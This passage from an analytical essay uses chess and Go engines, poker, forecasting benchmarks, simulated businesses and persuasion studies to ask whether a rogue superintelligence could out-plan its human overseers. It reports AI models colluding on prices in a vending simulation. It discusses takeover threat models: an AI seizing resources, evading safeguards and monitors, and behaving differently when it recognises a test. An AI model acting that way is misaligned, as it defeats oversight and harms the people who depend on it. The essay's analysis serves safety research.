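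Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games in which a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Fast games also help a network that cannot use extra time. GoteNoSente makes this point about Leela without search, which seemed no better than a master when its human opponents had more than 15 minutes for the game. In a test game against a weak chess program, it built a winning position and then lost its winning advantage with a natural-looking move that had a simple refutation.

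The new network also had trouble finishing games. It rated many winning moves as equally good and could switch between winning plans without completing any. When its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish's search to choose among them, so this demonstration of chess without search still used some search at the end.

Recognition has an advantage in positions where nothing decisive happens for a long time. In a fortress, for example, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side cannot break through. A program that counts pieces may search many moves ahead and still rate the stronger side as ahead, because that side still has more pieces at the end of every line. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a later Leela network, gives a position in which the network, without search, finds the only move that reaches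 a fortress and correctly rates the game as a draw.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays without an external search might still consider future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each, Leela makes a move, the opponent replies and Leela moves again.

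For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which Leela preferred a different move. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where Leela's second move would land, the effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. For the most important unrelated square, it was equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent. The second move's square should have had no special importance if the network chose its first move without regard to the second.

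They also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Setting a single number there to zero sharply reduced the probability the network gave to the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple formula could also predict Leela's second move from the numbers inside the network with 92 percent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions, because they selected puzzles where this was likely.

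Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method and found traces of moves up to Leela's fourth, with three replies by the opponent in between, though the traces of the fourth were faint. Interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose another, which suggests that it considered more than one.

Later research found that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final layer did not. The network showed much the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles as in those it solved. In 87 percent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network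 replaced the right move with a quiet one. When the researchers changed numbers inside the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved about 72 percent of these puzzles. Training had apparently biased the network toward safe moves, which are usually good but were wrong in these positions.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even plainer mistake by a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7 percent. A beginner who tried every check would have found the move in either position.

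### An endgame table and a positional sacrifice

The distinction between calculation and recognition is clearest in two kinds of move that surprise human experts. One kind comes from endgame tables, which are databases of perfect play. To build a table, a program starts with every position in which one side is already checkmated. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach one of these, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, which gives it the result of every position and the quickest way to win.

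In the forced checkmate that takes 262 moves, a king, rook and knight face a king and two knights. For most of it, the pieces move around the board without any progress a person can see. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The endgame table proves that each move is right, but the proof consists of billions of checked positions. A shorter explanation may exist, but nobody has found one. For some simpler endgames, the grandmaster John Nunn studied the tables and turned what he found into advice people could use.

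The other kind of move is a positional sacrifice, in which a player gives up material for a lasting advantage without quickly winning it back. AlphaZero did this in several of its games against Stockfish. Suppose it gives up a pawn to shut an enemy rook behind the rook's own pawns. By the usual count, AlphaZero is now one pawn behind. But a rook is worth five pawns, so if this one cannot take part in the next 20 moves, AlphaZero is effectively four pawns ahead where the game is being decided. An expert might not have thought of the sacrifice or trusted it, but can understand this explanation and use the idea in other games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the chess player Natasha Regan published a book of such explanations of AlphaZero's play in 2019.

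People who discuss superintelligence disagree about which of these its strategies would resemble. One argument, from an online discussion of how comprehensible superintelligence would be, is that endgame tables succeed through exhaustive search and memory, so they are poor evidence of what greater intelligence can do. Six different pieces can stand on a chessboard in about 54 billion ways, and each further piece multiplies the number by nearly 60. There are far more possible designs for a virus or a tiny machine. An AI that had to search them exhaustively would never finish, but one with the kind of intuition behind AlphaGo's 37th move might find good designs that no human would.

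The argument is persuasive about exhaustive search, but an AI rarely needs the perfect answer. A delivery driver with 20 stops has about 61 quadrillion possible round trips, counting a route and its reverse as one. Nobody needs to compare them all, because simple rules usually give an acceptable route. People can use the same rules, so in such cases an AI's extra calculation might save some fuel but not give it a decisive advantage.

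Chaos would also spoil most real-world plans of 262 exact steps. The main exception is computer software, because a program responds to the same input in the same way. An attacker can test a long sequence of strange inputs on a copy and rely on it to work on the original. People who defend computer systems should therefore be less confident than diplomats that they will see the sense in an opponent's plan while it is being carried out.

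### Predicting each kind of player

A chess engine that wins purely by calculation surprises people because its moves have consequences too many steps ahead for them to check. Its moves should therefore be easier to predict in quiet positions with few forcing moves.

When a player relies on recognition, an observer can study many of its decisions and learn its habits, such as Leela's preference for safe moves over sacrifices, without knowing the reasons behind them. Asking for the reasons may not help, since the fire lieutenant could not give his at first. Predictions based on these habits are least reliable in situations unlike those the observer has seen.

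In practice, calculation and recognition rarely occur separately. AlphaZero and Leela learned their policies by imitating the results of their own searches, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. Much of what looks like intuition in these networks is therefore a summary of earlier calculation, which then guides new calculation by directing the search toward promising moves.

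Combining recognition with calculation makes an engine harder to predict. Sandmann and colleagues took the puzzles that Leela's network had got wrong and let Leela search them with the settings used in its training. It then favoured the right move in 99.4 percent of them. Someone who had learned from the network's quick choices that Leela avoids sacrifices would have predicted nearly all of these moves wrongly. Sandmann and colleagues point out that language models which reason before answering work in a similar way, with the model guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning. Such a model's quick answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when it has more time to think.

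## Whether a weaker side can beat a better strategist

One objection to the chess comparison is that people would start with far more resources than a rogue AI. Chess players can measure what a head start is worth by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces.

### How an engine plays a piece down

An ordinary chess engine is poorly suited to odds games, where it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a rook down, every move loses to the best reply, so it has little basis for choosing moves that set traps.

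In the earlier minimax example, an engine programmed to assume perfect replies chose move B (+1 or 0) over move A (+3 or −5). If the opponent is instead a person who finds the refutation of A only one time in five, A is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5), or 1.4 on average, which is more than the +1 that B brings when the opponent makes a mistake.

Volunteers have built versions of Leela that play in roughly this way. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network starts a piece down, plays several hundred thousand games against networks that imitate human players, and learns from the results which moves people tend to miss. These versions also avoid even exchanges, because a side with eight units against nine is better off than a side with four against five. Sadler adds that an engine giving odds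 often has to make its position even worse, for instance by sacrificing pawns, to create chances of winning.

### Results at knight, rook and queen odds

In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Human side | Leela starts without | Time for the human | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | rapid and blitz | won 7–3 |
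| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | rapid and blitz | lost 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 min + 30 s | won 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | lost ½–8½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | lost 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | lost 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | lost 9–22 |
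| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | its queen, for Xiong's knight | 3 min + 1 s | won 20–14 |

Navara played before the volunteers had trained a network for odds games. Nine months later, Liang lost heavily to a trained network despite being rated 2687 and starting a knight ahead. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, called him the highest-rated player on record to receive knight odds from an engine.

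Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion rated 2473, did better because he had more time. According to VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, an old weakness of chess programs. He drew five of the other six.

Humans did far worse in short games. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, counted 177 recent knight-odds games by one international master, most of them blitz, and found 169 losses and two wins. In the same discussion, Kaufman reported that Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had also lost. By the time Nakamura played, players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4 percent in 80 blitz games (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him much more than an extra knight had, and its effect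 surprised him (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

The Jerusalem event gives the best evidence about slow chess. The players had an average rating of 2166 and could win money, and Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from the results that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. Leela's normal rating is above 3600. If the two scales were comparable, which is doubtful, the extra rook would make up for a gap of about 1,200 points, enough to turn an expected score of one in a thousand into an even match.

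Time mattered more than which piece Leela gave up. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The difference is almost 600 points, compared with about 200 between giving up a knight and giving up a rook. Some of it may be due to the opponents, since Leela tends to perform better against stronger players. Still, if an AI thought much faster than people, they could be in the position of blitz players, however many resources they started with.

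Players also had to play accurately to win, even with a large lead. No one in Jerusalem won a game at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 percent.

The queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026 shows roughly how large a handicap the best human players need to beat Leela at blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to outscore the program over 30 games. Leela scored more than 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

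### The dispute over queen odds

In an online discussion of AI safety, one commenter argued that because a person can beat Stockfish at queen odds, when it starts without its queen, people might also beat a rogue superintelligence if they had enough safeguards. These safeguards, which would act as the extra pieces, include tools for reading an AI's internal workings and other AIs that monitor what it does. The commenter thought people should focus on keeping the game unbalanced in their favor, and guessed that even trillions of dollars of training would not stop them from reliably winning at queen odds.

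Others replied that Stockfish is bad at odds games because its developers built it for normal chess. They argued that a superintelligence would know about the safeguards and could plan around them, and that it could also take actions unlike any legal chess move. Another person agreed that a human could beat a god in a sufficiently unbalanced game, but pointed out that nobody knows how unbalanced it has to be.

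The guess about training was wrong for the fastest games. When each player had one minute, the queen-odds version of Leela won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against people rated above 3000 on the website Lichess. People do better with more time. Kaufman wrote at the age of 78 that he generally lost to this version at blitz but generally won slower games.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little, because people make blind errors at that speed, and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman answered that masters rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He expected Leela's rating to be several hundred points lower in such games, and agreed that a person who starts a full queen ahead usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

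So no amount of skill overcomes a large enough handicap against a careful opponent with enough time. But the history of knight odds shows that the handicap needed is easy to underestimate. A grandmaster beat Leela 7–3 at knight odds, and within a year a version trained for the task was decisively beating some of the best players in the world at blitz. A safety margin based on the earlier version's games would have been too small. Chess players could discover this by playing more games. People who rely on safeguards also have to estimate how much each one is worth, because no rule guarantees that a monitoring tool will keep working as a rook does.

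### The blind spot in Go programs

A weaker side can also win without a head start if the stronger player has a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's move in any position.

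Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked this trick and repeated the training, the new adversary learned a better one. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

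The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it.

These results contradict the assumption behind Elo ratings that a single number can describe a player's strength. The adversary's 97 percent score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself far above the best professionals, but its games against amateurs would put it below those amateurs. Someone who forecast the match from KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have been almost certain that KataGo would win.

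People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own against a leading KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the method against several other top programs.

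KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. One repair trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, in case the old type had caused the weakness.

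| Program | Continuations examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row after the first shows the result for an attacker the researchers trained further against that program. They also found a different trick that gets the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. This trick won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched less. The repairs made attacks harder and required attackers to use more resources. But training against one known attack protected the programs mainly against that attack, whereas a person who understands the ring can easily avoid all its variants.

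A system can therefore play far above the human level on average and still make a mistake that a novice could learn to avoid. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence would have such blind spots, since it might notice after one loss what KataGo did not learn from thousands of examples. People had also used KataGo for about three years without exploiting this weakness, and they needed a computer search that could practise against a fixed copy to find it.

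### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, whereas people in a conflict conceal their strength and intentions. When information is hidden, the best strategy is often partly random. A person who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence.

Bluffing in poker follows the same logic. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100. The opponent can pay 100 to see the cards, and gains 200 if the bet was a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, paying is worth:

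⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0

Even an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs gains nothing on average by calling or folding. An observer can therefore know a planner's whole strategy and still be unable to predict the next move, for reasons unrelated to a capability gap.

Poker programs learn these frequencies by playing themselves. After each hand, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done, then chooses the better ones more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program's average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus used a form of this method to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Its average gain per hand was about a seventh of the larger of the two compulsory bets, so luck would easily hide its superiority in a short session.

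Stratego combines hidden pieces with long-range planning, and Tseng and colleagues note that its game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players in 2022. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods behind Libratus and DeepNash might also produce Go programs with fewer weaknesses.

Diplomacy is the closest of these games to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, make unenforceable promises, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planner, entered an online league anonymously in 2022. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Cicero played like a skilled human, and its advantage was much smaller than Leela's at chess. With seven players, no strategy protects a player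 against all the others, so weaker players can stop a stronger one if they cooperate.

### How real conflict differs from a board game

A side can lose its lead in money, factories and weapons if its opponent takes them. Real conflict is more like shogi than chess in this respect, because shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Whoever steals money or hacks a computer can likewise use it. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources and its opponents have 100. It needs 100 successes to pull ahead if each one destroys an opposing unit, but only 50 if each one transfers a unit to the AI, and those successes may get easier as its share grows. People can also take resources back, for instance by freezing an account or disconnecting a data centre, if they notice in time.

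The rules can also change. An AI could look for moves outside them, as some language models did when they got help from Stockfish to beat Stockfish. But at first people control more of the rules than a chess player does. They can decide what an AI has access to and refuse to start the game. People defending what they already have may also need only a draw, while a chess player who is a queen up still has to deliver checkmate to win. Leela often allowed early draws when it played at odds, though these did not help anyone who wanted the prize.

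Chess players can try again after losing. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the queen-for-knight program, and credited much of his success to practice against the queen-odds version. The better player also doesn't win every game, and Nakamura won the first of his 16 games. But if one defeat were permanent for humanity while a defeated AI could be followed by another, people would have to keep winning. If they had a 95 percent chance of winning each of 20 independent contests, they would win all 20 only about 36 percent of the time.

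Practice also made both kinds of upset possible. Wang and colleagues' adversary trained against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and Leela's odds versions trained against imitations of human players. An AI that learned from each encounter would be harder to beat. When the professionals playing Libratus probed it for weaknesses, the program improved its strategy overnight in the situations they had steered it into. Developers could rehearse against a fixed copy of an AI before releasing it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. But a superintelligence might recognise a rehearsal and play differently, which KataGo could not do. It could also rehearse against models of people, who cannot adapt as quickly as Libratus did.

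## How well current AI systems forecast, plan and surprise their makers

Board games have known rules and end within hours, so they can only hint at how far ahead an AI could plan in politics or business. More direct evidence now comes from tests in which AI systems forecast world events, run simulated companies and try to change voters' minds. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but some of the results are still evidence about how far skill can extend a planner's foresight. Others show only what the models of 2026 could do.

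### The Brier score

As the Deep Blue example showed, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. A useful score must also reward people for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the Brier score does both. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

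A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June. If the countries sign, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, it is 0.64. A person who says 80 percent every time and is right 80 percent of the time averages 0.16, while one who always says 50 percent averages 0.25. Exaggerating certainty makes the score worse, so someone who says 95 percent but is still right only 80 percent of the time averages about 0.18.

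### How far ahead the best people can see

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of online volunteers. Each year the project put its most accurate 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. About 70 percent of the superforecasters kept that rank the following year, so their success was not mostly luck.

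*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains that the tournament used an older form of the Brier score, which is twice as high as the formula above gives for yes-or-no questions. The best individual in the second year scored 0.14, or about 0.07 by the newer formula. Someone who was 93 percent sure of every answer, and right 93 percent of the time, would score about the same.

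Sotala noted that these forecasters did better at predicting events 300 days ahead than others did at 100 days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives the comparison as 300 days against 60, citing a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues that measured how reliably each group distinguished events that would happen from those that would not. On either figure, the more skilled forecasters could make useful predictions at least three times as far ahead.

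Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit of what can be predicted. An hour of training also made volunteers more accurate in all four years, so untrained people had not reached that limit. Neither result shows how much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

Sotala argues that if a few more variables can triple a forecaster's range, moderately larger simulations might make an AI drastically more capable. In one of Klein's cases, a professor needed only three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named two of the three and relied on their political views. The professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive factories more cautiously than it had said it would. Adding the government's caution to the model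 might improve the next forecast, but nobody knows whether further variables would keep helping as much as the first few.

Human forecasts are much worse at longer range. The tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away, and Kokotajlo notes that world politics seems somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but far harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. In an earlier tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple methods such as extending the current trend. This supports Barak and Edelman's claim that a rule of thumb is hard to beat over long periods. But experts who do worse than chance are making avoidable mistakes, so their scores don't show how accurate long-range forecasts could be.

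### AI systems against the best human forecasters

An AI forecasting system is usually a language model inside a program that organises its research. The startup Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems, including ones from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was the highest-ranked AI at the time. Half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from questions about data series such as economic statistics, where a computer's ability to look up past figures helps.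 The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, which often concern events without close precedents. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions too, the first AI to do so.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison because it still measures AI systems against human forecasts that all date from 2024. The newest systems and the superforecasters have not answered the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. For example, if the superforecasters averaged 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.15, and an AI averaged 0.12 on harder questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.17, both beat the typical forecaster by 0.05 and count as equals. The adjustment is reasonable, but its errors can grow as the two sets of questions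 get further apart in time. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids it by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's answers from the AI. In each tournament, it compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

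| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between professional forecasters and bots nearly closed within a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but Metaculus reports that nine of the ten did so in the spring.

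In the Metaculus results, the summer's team of ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 did worse, scoring −12.08. This suggests that the gain from adding forecasters runs out quickly when the extra ones are worse than the first few. One might otherwise expect an AI that could run as many copies of itself as it liked to gain even more from teamwork than the human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who were 23 percent more accurate in teams than alone.

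In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead.

Nearly all the evidence comes from such short horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers had the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the startup Mantic believes that people are still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 percent,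 and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The three may agree because the forecast is sound or because they rely on the same evidence, and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

AI forecasters can get quick feedback by practising on past events, which could be an advantage at long range. A developer can give a model only the information available on some past date, score its forecast, change the instructions and run it again. Slow feedback holds back human experts such as parole officers, and people can't practise predicting events whose outcomes they already know. The method works only if the model did not learn the result in training, which makes it harder to use on events from long ago.

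Some developers have also made money from their systems' forecasts. One turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat this because his AI had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Better forecasts can bring large gains at first, but the gains shrink as the forecaster uses up the best opportunities and rivals catch up.

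So far, these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, which implies that the bots will level off near the professionals. The improvement from spring to summer was too small to be significant, so it fits either levelling off or steady progress that one season is too short to reveal. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within two years.

### Simulated businesses

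Planning, unlike forecasting, requires acting and then dealing with consequences that may not appear for months. Researchers have built simulated companies to test how well AI systems do this. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an AI agent runs a startup for 500 simulated days. Customers pay on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and a mistake may show up only later, when customers leave and the company's reputation suffers.

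Early results were poor. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026) had eleven models manage a company's resources for 132 simulated months. Only 16 percent of the runs reached the end, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

If the risk of ruin is the same every month, 16 percent survival over eleven years corresponds to a monthly risk of only about 1.4 percent. Halving that risk would raise survival to about 40 percent. The result is evidence that the models of early 2026 plan poorly over long periods, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because a modest gain in reliability would greatly improve survival.

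In August, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year. They negotiated with suppliers, handled returns and coped with promotions, natural disasters and broken supply chains. No model scored best on all seven of the benchmark's measures. As with the KataGo adversary, a single number would have hidden many of the differences between systems. The most capable current model may therefore not be the best at every part of a plan.

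Models can also keep a simulated business going for a year against competitors. The AI safety company Andon Labs runs a vending machine simulation that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In one version, three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars.

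An economist would recognise all of this, since companies that agree to fix prices are each tempted to cheat, and such agreements often collapse as a result. The episode slightly supports the view that shared constraints lead planners to familiar strategies. However, these models had learned from human writing, which contains many accounts of price-fixing, so an AI that had never read about it would be a better test.

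### Unfamiliar games and open-ended work

A planner that faces people in a rich domain will often meet situations it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. Scores then rose quickly:

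| Date | Model | Standard or neutral setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| Before September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September figures and the earlier record come from eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

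Chess skill seemed unlikely to carry over to diplomacy because recognition is often limited to one domain. ARC-AGI-3 measures a more general ability, learning a new domain on the spot. AI scores on it rose from under 1 percent to more than 70 percent in eight months, which favours the view that AI planners will not stay confined to what they trained on. The rise does not show superhuman planning, since people could already solve every game. The games are also short and self-contained, with no opponent trying to stop the player.

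The same model scored 70.3 percent in one setup and 100 percent in the other, and this difference also matters for safety. As with Leela at knight odds, anyone who estimated the model's ability from a setup that did not suit it would have left too small a margin.

Progress looks less impressive on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

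The models' failures on research tasks are more informative than their scores. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A planner that cannot tell a good result from a mediocre one has little to guide its corrections, and it needs to correct its plans often to succeed in a chaotic world. This weakness does not show in the same way in mathematics, where a proof checker can check whether a model has succeeded, as Lean did for the matrix multiplication result.

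Epoch's finding is therefore evidence against current AI systems' ability to plan over long periods in fields without a clear test of success. It covers only particular models, judged by one organisation's standards. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that this kind of gap may not be permanent.

### Persuading people

Many stories of an AI takeover depend on the AI getting people to do what it wants. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

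The donations are the more important result. They bear more directly than a debate does on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because donors give up money. But people who donate usually approve of the cause, so the study does not show that an AI could persuade a guard to open a door.

Covert influence worked much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

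This is a problem for a planner that wants to steer a country without anyone noticing, because the method that worked was visible, and people could discuss, report or ban it. But the study covered only one policy over two months, and a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may get few opportunities. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close vote if it reached enough people.

Individuals are also hard to predict, even when the average effect is large. Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy from 50 to 71 percent. An AI that talked to 1,000 people could forecast the number of supporters to within about 30. But if it predicted that each person would support the policy, it would be wrong for 29 percent of them. An AI could therefore rely on persuasion more safely to win an election than to get a particular official's signature.

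### How well people predict AI systems

Schut and colleagues in effect tested how well four grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters got a quarter of the moves right before seeing its analysis. Outside games, scored forecasts are usually about how well AI systems will perform, which is easier to check than how they will behave.

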